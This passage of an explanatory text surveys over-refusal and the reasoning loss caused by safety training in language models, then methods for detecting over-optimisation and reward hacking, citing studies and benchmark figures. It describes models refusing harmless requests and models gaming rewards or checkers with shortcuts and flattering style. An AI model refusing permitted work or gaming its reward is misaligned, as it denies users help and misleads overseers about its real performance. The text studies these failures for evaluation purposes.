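Unlike rules on format, length and style, safety rules can require a model not to answer at all. Training on them can make a model less useful in two ways. In *over-refusal*, the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The *safety tax* is a fall in general ability, usually reasoning, that follows safety training. A model can have either problem without the other.

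### How refusals spread

Much safety training uses examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. These examples teach a model to refuse but do not show it which requests to answer. For example, a refusal to explain how to kill a neighbour is consistent with a rule against violence, a rule against the word "kill" and a rule against answering anything.

Rewards can have the same gap. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, answering a harmful request costs H, and refusing a harmless one costs C. Refusing is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

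p > C / (C + H).

If the penalty for answering a harmful request (H) is nine times the penalty for refusing a harmless one (C), the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. But if training uses only harmful prompts, the model is never penalised for refusing a harmless one, so C is effectively zero and refusing everything earns the highest reward.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, show how much the choice of training examples affects refusals of harmless prompts. They started from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters that answered every harmless prompt in the XSTest suite. They fine-tuned copies on three safety datasets, using either ten examples or the full set of about 1,000. The table shows the percentage of the harmless prompts that each copy still answered.

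| Dataset | Ten examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 30.2 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 43.8 | 81.2 |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse about half or more of the harmless prompts, so over-refusal doesn't require long training. With two of the datasets, more examples reduced over-refusal. The improvement with R1-ACT probably comes from the mix of examples. The full dataset teaches the model to write down whether a request is harmful before it replies, but the ten examples contained only harmful requests. The number of examples also changed, but adding examples made little difference with DirectRefusal, which contains only harmful questions.

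Developers can reduce over-refusal by including harmless requests in training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests for this purpose.

### Early cases

Researchers saw safety training go too far before they had a standard test for over-refusal. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained models on feedback from another model that applied written principles. Over-trained models could answer harmful prompts too harshly or include the same stock reassurance in most of those answers. The paper describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law. The problem was how these models responded to harmful prompts, and they did not necessarily refuse harmless ones.

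XSTest made over-refusal measurable in 2023 with a set of 250 harmless prompts. It also includes 200 harmful ones, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts alone. People wrote the prompts by hand, which kept the set small. OR-Bench (2024) instead used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that sound similar. It covers far more topics, but if a model mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless, a sensible refusal counts as a mistake.

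In February 2024 Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app. Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, such as football players of different ethnicities, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, like "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some entirely harmless prompts.

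In both cases the system enforced a constraint more widely than anyone wanted, though only the excess caution is over-refusal. Raghavan doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model's parameters, the instructions added to users' prompts, or both. This is therefore an example of excessive enforcement, but it doesn't show that too much training caused it.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports refusals of harmless requests alongside responses to harmful ones. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A response to a harmful request counts as safe if it doesn't help with the harm. In the table, "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "app" means the claude.ai chat service with its usual system prompt.

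| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API (%) | App (%) | Harmless requests refused, API (%) | App (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09 | – | 0.03 | – |

A model that refuses more harmless requests is not always safer. On the API, Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless requests, yet Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded more safely to harmful ones. The app's system prompt, however, made every model both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Each model had the same parameters in the app as on the API, so training cannot explain the increase in refusals.

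Rates this low may also mean that the prompts are too easy. Anthropic describes the benign prompts as about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer, and a test with more borderline requests would probably produce more refusals. Anthropic found a less favourable balance when it tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its coding tool. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

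Other developers report their progress in ways that make comparison difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats. In a separate test with prompts designed to get round its safety training on cybersecurity, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those prompts are much harder than ordinary harmful requests, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that unjustified refusals stayed low, but gives safety results as changes from the previous model.

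Users can meet many more refusals than tests of the model alone suggest, because developers also run separate filters. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system passed about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's API test, which excluded the separate filters, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent of harmless requests.

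Anthropic acknowledges that its filters for Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity uses, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch. Retraining the model would not remove these refusals, because they come from the filters.

### Training safe completions

Training a model either to answer or to refuse works badly when the same information can serve good and bad purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. o3 fully answered a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance when it was worded like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when the wording was a little more suspicious. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent instead of the danger of its own answer.

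OpenAI changed this when it trained GPT-5. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion* that gives general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations as well as direct answers.

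Suppose the reward for a response is its helpfulness, h, multiplied by its safety, s. For a risky request, a full answer with h = 1 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, a general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, and a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. A reward based only on whether the model refused would have given the bare refusal the maximum reward. Multiplication also means that a severe violation, with s = 0, gets no reward however helpful it is.

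The product can still reward some violations, though. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, more than the fully compliant overview. A model can therefore score higher by violating the safety constraint slightly, unless even slight violations sharply lower the safety score.

OpenAI also loosened its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new test is whether the response would meaningfully help someone do harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, is now acceptable. Some earlier refusals were therefore correct under the old policy, which OpenAI later decided was too strict.

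Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether they were trained on refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear. It was about as safe as the other version elsewhere, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

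A model judge rated the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3. Scores rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. The large gain is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the model should still decline most malicious requests and can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many wrongful refusals disappeared.

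Human reviewers' ratings largely matched the model judge's. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings didn't just measure how well the model followed it.

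The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe responses tended to contain less dangerous detail. On prompts that could lead to dangerous biological information, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

The controlled comparison supports the new training as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the product reward, because the supervised examples changed too. xAI has since used similar techniques in certain domains for Grok 4.20.

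### The safety tax

Safety training adjusts many of the same parameters that a model uses for reasoning, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. For example, training a model on refusals that follow only two sentences of reasoning teaches it to refuse, but may also teach it to keep its reasoning that short.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this damage in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes through the data. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, has long reasoning written for each question.

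The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. Each cell lists the results before safety training, after DirectRefusal and after SafeChain.

| Model | GPQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 35.4 / 51.5 | 60.4 / 0.8 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 40.4 / 54.5 | 50.7 / 6.3 / 42.1 |
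| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 34.8 / 41.4 | 29.5 / 1.2 / 30.5 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the DeepSeek and LIMO models and about 23 in s1.1. Averaged over GPQA and two maths tests, s1.1 fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. That is below the 40.8 per cent scored by the Qwen model it was built from, so safety training more than cancelled the gain from reasoning training. On MATH-500, one of the maths tests, its accuracy on 500 problems fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

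The reasoning training had made the models less safe. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of the questions, while the reasoning-trained s1.1 gave them to 60.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other.

The SafeChain results don't fit a trade-off in which models lose ability and gain safety at a fixed rate. LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or two questions on GPQA, but it also gained less safety than s1.1 did.

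### Rewriting the safety examples

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a larger DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain's examples, making them similar to the smaller model's own writing. Xie and colleagues tested the broader idea that safety training damages reasoning when its examples are unlike what the model would write itself.

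The mathematics of fine-tuning makes this plausible. A model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For each token in an example, supervised training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gave it. The increase is 99 times larger for a token with a probability of 0.01 than for one with a probability of 0.99. Training on unfamiliar wording therefore changes the model much more than training on familiar wording with the same meaning.

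Xie and colleagues' remedy is to have the model rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words, then train it on the rewrites. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or turns into commentary on the task, the method uses the original instead.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 per cent on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. On three safety tests, it gave safe responses to an average of 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts. The table shows the results after training on each full dataset.

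| Dataset | Accuracy: original / rewritten (%) | Safe responses: original / rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 48.7 | 99.5 / 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 44.1 | 98.4 / 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 42.3 | 98.4 / 98.4 |

Rewriting the training examples recovered 77 per cent of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, 58 per cent with R1-ACT and 20 per cent with STAR-1. It also reduced the loss in the larger s1.1-32B, whose average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 per cent with the original DirectRefusal examples but only to 60.1 per cent with the rewritten ones. But on one test that includes attempts to trick the model, rewriting lowered the larger model's share of safe responses from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent.

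In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. As the share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. They had also trained on different numbers of original examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6 per cent with 100 examples to 16.4 per cent with 600. The two experiments gave 29.0 and 16.4 per cent for what appears to be the same condition, 600 examples with none rewritten. Small differences between runs may therefore mean little, but the 37-point gain from rewriting is much larger than this 12.6-point discrepancy.

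These experiments show that the form of the examples matters, but they don't show that unfamiliarity fully explains why. The original DirectRefusal examples all share the same short reasoning, so rewriting makes them more varied, and perhaps longer, as well as more familiar. Xie and colleagues could separate these effects by having a different model rewrite the examples, which would add variety without making them resemble the trained model's own writing.

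They also found that the more a model's answers to maths problems differed from those it gave before safety training, the lower its accuracy was. This correlation is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because a model that can no longer solve the problems will write different answers whatever caused the loss of ability.

Rewriting is unlikely to cure over-refusal. A dataset of refusals still contains only refusals after the model has rephrased them.

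### Training safety and reasoning together

Developers can train on reasoning problems during safety training instead of changing the safety examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAVeR²* with DeepSeek reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and with the 671-billion-parameter R1. After a brief supervised stage, they trained the models with GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning problems.

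For harmful requests, the reward has four parts. GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer gives useful advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but a learned judge produces them, and only the maths and coding rewards are verifiable in the usual sense.

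At each step, the method calculates the direction in which the parameters should move to improve safety, s, and the direction that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, so that their dot product s·r is negative, it removes the part of s that works against r:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). The safety step s would move the first parameter the wrong way for reasoning. The corrected step is (0, 0.8), which keeps only the part of s that doesn't conflict with r. If s and r don't conflict, the method leaves s unchanged.

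Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected safety step doesn't reduce the reasoning reward, and that any remaining loss is limited by the squared sizes of the steps. The guarantee covers the reasoning problems used to calculate r, but not other abilities unless they depend on the parameters in the same way.

The average over maths, coding and knowledge tests barely changed, going from 45.9 to 47.4 per cent for the smallest model, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the next. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

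Some losses do not show in the averages. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. Part of the method's success may come from the extra training on reasoning problems, which could offset damage from the safety training. To find out, Sun and colleagues would have to compare their model with a copy trained for just as long on the reasoning problems alone.

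The data mixture seems to matter at least as much as the correction. When Sun and colleagues removed the correction from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, its MATH-500 score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 per cent and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.7 to 32.5. When they instead removed the reasoning problems, the scores were 90.6 and 30.1.

Over-refusal rose sharply even though general ability held up. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, averaged over three tests. After safety training that included no harmless requests, it refused 47.7 per cent. Including harmless requests, and rewarding the model for recognising and answering them, cut this to 22.3 per cent. The correction could not have prevented the increase, because r measures success at reasoning problems, not willingness to answer sensitive questions.

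The severity of the remaining problem varies considerably across the three tests. The final model refused 10 per cent of harmless requests in XSTest, 18 per cent in OKTest and 39 per cent in the FalseReject test, even though its harmless training requests came from the FalseReject collection.

### What causes the loss of ability

Safety training can make a model much safer without reducing its ability, so the goal of safety is not itself to blame when ability falls. Xie and colleagues found one such case when they trained only a small set of added parameters, using a technique called QLoRA, on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. The share of safe responses from s1.1-7B rose from 38.3 to 98.7 per cent, and its average accuracy rose from 57.8 to 59.2. LIMO's accuracy fell after SafeChain without any gain in safety, so greater safety cannot explain that loss.

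Oddly, QLoRA training on the original examples left the three safety scores unchanged, so it apparently taught the model nothing about refusing. That makes the comparison between original and rewritten examples hard to interpret, but the finding that one model became much safer and kept its accuracy still holds.

The strength of the training contributes to the loss of accuracy. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised safe responses to 89.3 per cent, and about 1,000 raised them to 99.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by 40 points between 100 and 600 examples. Much of the damage therefore came after most of the safety gain, as expected if the safety constraint was over-optimised. A developer who tracked accuracy during training could have stopped earlier.

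But how the model learns to be safe seems to matter more than how much it learns. Rewriting the training examples without changing their number raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points and kept the average safety score within about 3 points. Training on STAR-1 also lowered the accuracy of s1.1-7B by 17 points in experiments by Xie and colleagues, but lowered that of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by only 4 points in experiments by Sun and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tests and training settings differed, but the same examples evidently don't always reduce accuracy by the same amount.

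As a further control, researchers could train a model on 1,000 harmless questions with the same short, fixed reasoning as DirectRefusal but with ordinary answers instead of refusals. If it lost as much accuracy, the safety content would have had little to do with the damage.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable with ordinary fine-tuning. Even when trained on its own rewritten examples, s1.1-7B ended 9 points below its starting accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models that researchers trained for safety only after the models had learned to reason. Training for both reasoning and safety throughout may reduce the loss, as the results for SAVeR² suggest.

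### How much over-refusal is acceptable

Under the rule p > C / (C + H), the right amount of caution depends on the danger. If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the requests it refuses might then be harmless, and the developer could have intended this.

Developers set stricter limits for some models and users than for others. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter because the model had become more capable in that field. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18.

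People also disagree about which requests are harmful. Huang and colleagues treat "what is the f word in spanish?" as harmful, although a language teacher might well answer it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a requested dose for an injection and then explained how to inject more safely. The grading was deliberately conservative and flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use, but a public health worker might rate these replies among the model's best.

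A developer choosing between the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model has to trade safety against refusals of harmless requests. The version trained without harmless requests responded safely to 99.0 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 96.1 per cent for the version trained with them, but it refused about 25 more of every 100 harmless requests.

If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the stricter version is better only when a harmful answer is at least 8.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a harmful answer has to be about 8,600 times as bad. Helping with a biological weapon might be that bad, but using a swear word surely isn't. The actual figures would differ because these test prompts are harder than most people's requests, but measuring refusal rates can't show how much worse one mistake is than the other.

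Some over-refusal is a fault however one weighs helpfulness against safety. In the same tests, a model trained on STAR-1 refused 35.0 per cent of harmless requests and responded safely to 94.3 per cent of harmful ones. Its additional refusals did not make it safer than the SAVeR² model trained with harmless requests, which refused fewer harmless requests and responded safely to more harmful ones.

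## Detecting over-optimisation

Over-optimisation can lower a main-task score, but so can a difficult constraint, a longer prompt or a faulty scoring program. A single score doesn't show which of these is the cause, so developers need to compare scores. In the most informative comparison, they test a model on the same prompts with and without the constraint, both before and after training, and score the main task separately from the constraint.

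### Four results from the same prompts

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems without a constraint and 74 per cent with it. Two developers then train copies of the model to obey the constraint, with these invented results.

| Model | Solved without the constraint (%) | Solved with the constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 74 |
| Copy A, after training | 80 | 62 |
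| Copy B, after training | 70 | 64 |

Before training, the constraint already lowered the score by 6 points. In copy A the gap has grown to 18 points, so training added a loss of 12 points, all of it on constrained requests, as one would expect if the model had learned a shortcut that satisfies the checker. Copy B has lost 10 points both with and without the constraint, which suggests a general loss of ability or a habit that has spread to ordinary requests.

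The 6 points are only a rough estimate of the loss inherent in the constraint. A more skilled model might lose less while obeying it. The untrained model may also have ignored the constraint in many replies, in which case its score of 74 partly reflects answers that didn't comply. It therefore helps to look separately at prompts where the model complied both before and after training. Yoon and colleagues did this and found a loss of 1.26 points in quality.

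They compared leading models with and without constraints, but compared small models before and after training. The fall in Tülu 3 8B's AlpacaEval 2 score that Pyatkin and colleagues reported was on requests with no added constraint, so at least some of that damage was general, as in copy B.

Random variation matters more here than in a before-and-after comparison, because the result depends on four scores. If each score varies independently with a standard deviation of s, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 2s. Lambert gives typical values of s, based on repeated evaluations of the same models, as 1.48 points for the science test GPQA and 0.25 for the maths test MATH. The gap would have to grow by about 6 points on GPQA, but only 1 point on MATH, before evaluation noise became an unlikely explanation.

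Repeating the evaluation reduces that noise but not the differences between training runs. *SimHack* (2026), which records 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, found that the point at which reward hacking begins depends on the training recipe, the starting model and chance. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about a training method.

### A paired test

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems twice, once with a constraint and once without. It solves 110 both times, 30 only without the constraint, 12 only with it, and 48 neither time. Its score falls from 70 per cent without the constraint to 61 per cent with it.

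*McNemar's test* asks whether chance could explain such a gap. It uses only the 42 problems on which the two results differ. If the constraint made no difference, each of those problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, giving about 21 and 21. With b problems solved only without the constraint and c solved only with it, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7.

Chance would produce a value at least this large about 0.55 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.0055). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction for small samples, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring and gives p ≈ 0.009. Calculating p exactly from the probabilities of 42 coin tosses gives 0.008.

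Pairing makes the test more sensitive because, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, it controls for the difficulty of each item. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 problems, the same 9-point gap would have p ≈ 0.06. The p-value also depends on the number of disagreements. If 60 problems were solved only one way and 42 only the other, the net loss would still be 9 points, but p would be about 0.07.

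The test shows that the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points. The test also doesn't identify the cause. The constraint may rule out good answers, the longer prompt may make the model less accurate, or the scorer may fail to read correct answers in the required form. A control prompt like Fan's, which asks for the same content in prose, helps test the second possibility. The result also can't show that training did any harm, because the same model produced both sets of answers. Showing that would require running the paired test on the constrained answers from before and after training.

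Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, applied the test to 164 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 79.3 per cent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 73.2 per cent when it also cast the model as an expert and stressed the task's importance. The reported odds ratio of 2.25 implies that 18 problems were solved only with the simpler prompt and 8 only with the longer one. The uncorrected formula gives p ≈ 0.05 and the exact test gives the reported 0.076, so the choice of formula can decide whether a borderline result counts as significant.

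They got a much stronger result, p = 0.004, by comparing the model's best score under a single constraint with its worst under three. Their 27 prompt conditions allow 351 pairs, and the most extreme pair will tend to look significant even if the constraints do little. The 12.2-point degradation they report for the combination of JSON, expert persona and moderate urgency is measured against a prediction that adds up the gains from each constraint alone. The model solved 73.8 per cent of the 164 problems with no constraints, and only one fewer problem with the combination.

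Choosing the comparison in advance avoids much of this trouble. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) set its rule before running any model. An answer format would count as helpful only if it raised the pooled score by at least 20 points, with p below 0.05, and improved every model's score.

### Varying the constraint weight

A paired test at one constraint weight can reveal harm, but not how much weight it takes to cause it. To find out, a developer trains copies of the model at several weights and plots main-task performance against the constraint score.

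| Constraint weight | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 69 |
| 1 | 93 | 64 |
| 3 | 95 | 52 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 gains 45 points of compliance and loses 1 point on the main task. Raising it from 1 to 3 gains 2 points of compliance and loses 12 on the main task. A developer who tried only 0 and 3 would see the 18-point loss but miss that a smaller weight achieves most of the compliance with almost no loss on the main task. The weights tested should include zero, with the others spaced by multiples, because performance can stay level over a tenfold range and then drop suddenly, as it did in the three-response example.

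Plotting against the constraint score instead of the weight also allows a fair comparison between methods, because the same weight can exert very different pressure under different training procedures. Yoon and colleagues plotted six sizes of the CALIF bonus, from 0.001 to 1, alongside their KL penalties. All six CALIF models roughly kept the original response quality, and CALIF gained more compliance than a KL penalty strong enough to preserve the same quality.

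That second curve matters because the last rows of the table could reflect an unavoidable trade-off. If another method achieves the same compliance with better answers, at least part of the loss was avoidable. If nobody has found such a method, it remains unclear whether any of the loss was avoidable.

### Constraints and tasks absent from training

A model may also show no sign of over-optimisation because the test resembles its training. ComplexBench, which tests models on instructions with several requirements, makes this easy to see because it scores different kinds of requirement separately. The table shows results from Yoon and colleagues, averaged over their five model settings.

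| ComplexBench score | Before training | After training on checks alone | After CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

The score for format and length is the one closest to the constraints used in training. After training on checks alone, it rose in four of the five settings, while the score for usefulness and accuracy fell in all five. Across nine measures from three benchmarks, training on checks alone improved 14 of 45 results, while CALIF improved 40.

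Testing a model on new constraints is not enough to detect over-optimisation if the test ignores the content of the answer. Tülu 3 8B, for example, improved on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints while its ordinary replies got worse.

Testing on new items also guards against mistaking a chance result for a real effect. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, models had to reject flawed mechanical designs. One answer format seemed to help on the items where the researchers first noticed the effect. On new items, it produced four more rejections in one set, fewer rejections in two others and no change in a fourth.

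Lambert recommends evaluating many models on a largely fixed set of tests to learn which scores rarely move. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU are usually stable, and a drop of 10 to 20 points on any stable test suggests that something in the training set-up is badly broken. Over-optimisation can have a much smaller effect on these scores. Tülu 3 8B, for example, lost only 2.3 points on MMLU while losing more than a third of its wins on AlpacaEval 2.

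### Warning signs during training

Developers can't run every comparison at every step, so they also watch signals that are easier to measure. One of the simplest is falling reply length, which would have revealed the collapse towards one-word answers. But length can also rise when a model exploits its reward. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for likely text without an upper limit on the likelihood, replies more than tripled in length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. A developer who tracked both length and repetition would have noticed either failure.

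If the reply becomes less likely given the request alone, that is a more direct sign that the model has stopped answering the request. This happened alongside the loss of quality in every setting where Yoon and colleagues trained only on checks.

Rising KL divergence is harder to interpret. Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But a model can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a low value does not prove that the model is safe.

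Another approach is to score the language model with a second reward model that isn't used to train it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Such a gap is a useful warning, but both halves of the dataset reflect the preferences of the same raters. If the raters liked long answers, both scores would keep rising as the answers got longer.

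Wang and colleagues also describe *evaluator stress tests*, which make controlled changes to the model's replies during training. Some changes affect only the formatting, while others damage the meaning. If the reward changes a lot when the formatting changes but hardly at all when the meaning is damaged, recent gains in reward probably came from style.

### Reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether disagreement among several reward models could also prevent over-optimisation. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. They then compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

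Suppose the five models give an ordinary reply scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. A strange reply that exploits a flaw in the first model gets 6, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The strange reply has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0. Ranking by lowest score favours the ordinary reply, 1.9 against 1. Subtracting a variance penalty from the average, with λ = 0.5, also favours the ordinary reply, about 2.0 against 0.3.

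The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, the lowest-score and variance methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

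Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. The two cautious methods reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members differ. Models trained on the same labels from the same starting network tend to share that network's blind spots. If five models all overrate confident answers, their scores will agree and the ensemble will miss the error. Once training uses all five scores, none of them is a held-out measure.

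### Deciding when to stop

A held-out score that peaks and then falls is the clearest signal to stop, but noise can make the score dip in a healthy run too. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that ends training after two consecutive falls and keeps the best saved version. They compared it with two simpler rules in a simulator, where they knew which runs were over-optimising.

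| Rule for stopping | Over-optimising runs stopped (%) | Other runs stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in held-out score | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Every RLHF run stops halfway | 100 | 64.5 |

Of the runs that the first rule stopped, 98.3 per cent were over-optimising. The rule in the last row stops every RLHF run, so its result shows that the "other runs" must include jobs that weren't RLHF. Counting only healthy RLHF runs would raise the first rule's false alarm rate to about 2.3 per cent, which is still low. It would raise the second rule's to about 38 per cent, the same as the share of over-optimising runs that rule caught, so a levelling loss gave no information about which RLHF runs were over-optimising.

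These error rates depend heavily on the simulator. Zhang and colleagues simulated over-optimising runs whose held-out scores peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then declined, and healthy runs whose scores rose to the end apart from noise. A real run may instead level off. If its scores then vary independently around a fixed value, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order, and just over half of such runs would trigger the rule within six evaluations. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, but it would be wrong to count it as over-optimisation.

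The frequency of evaluation also matters. The default was one evaluation for every 15 per cent of training. If a run peaks at 65 per cent, the next evaluations come at 75 and 90 per cent, so a rule that waited for four falls would almost never act in time. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluating every 5 per cent saved 24 per cent of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent.

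### A good style that broke a naming rule

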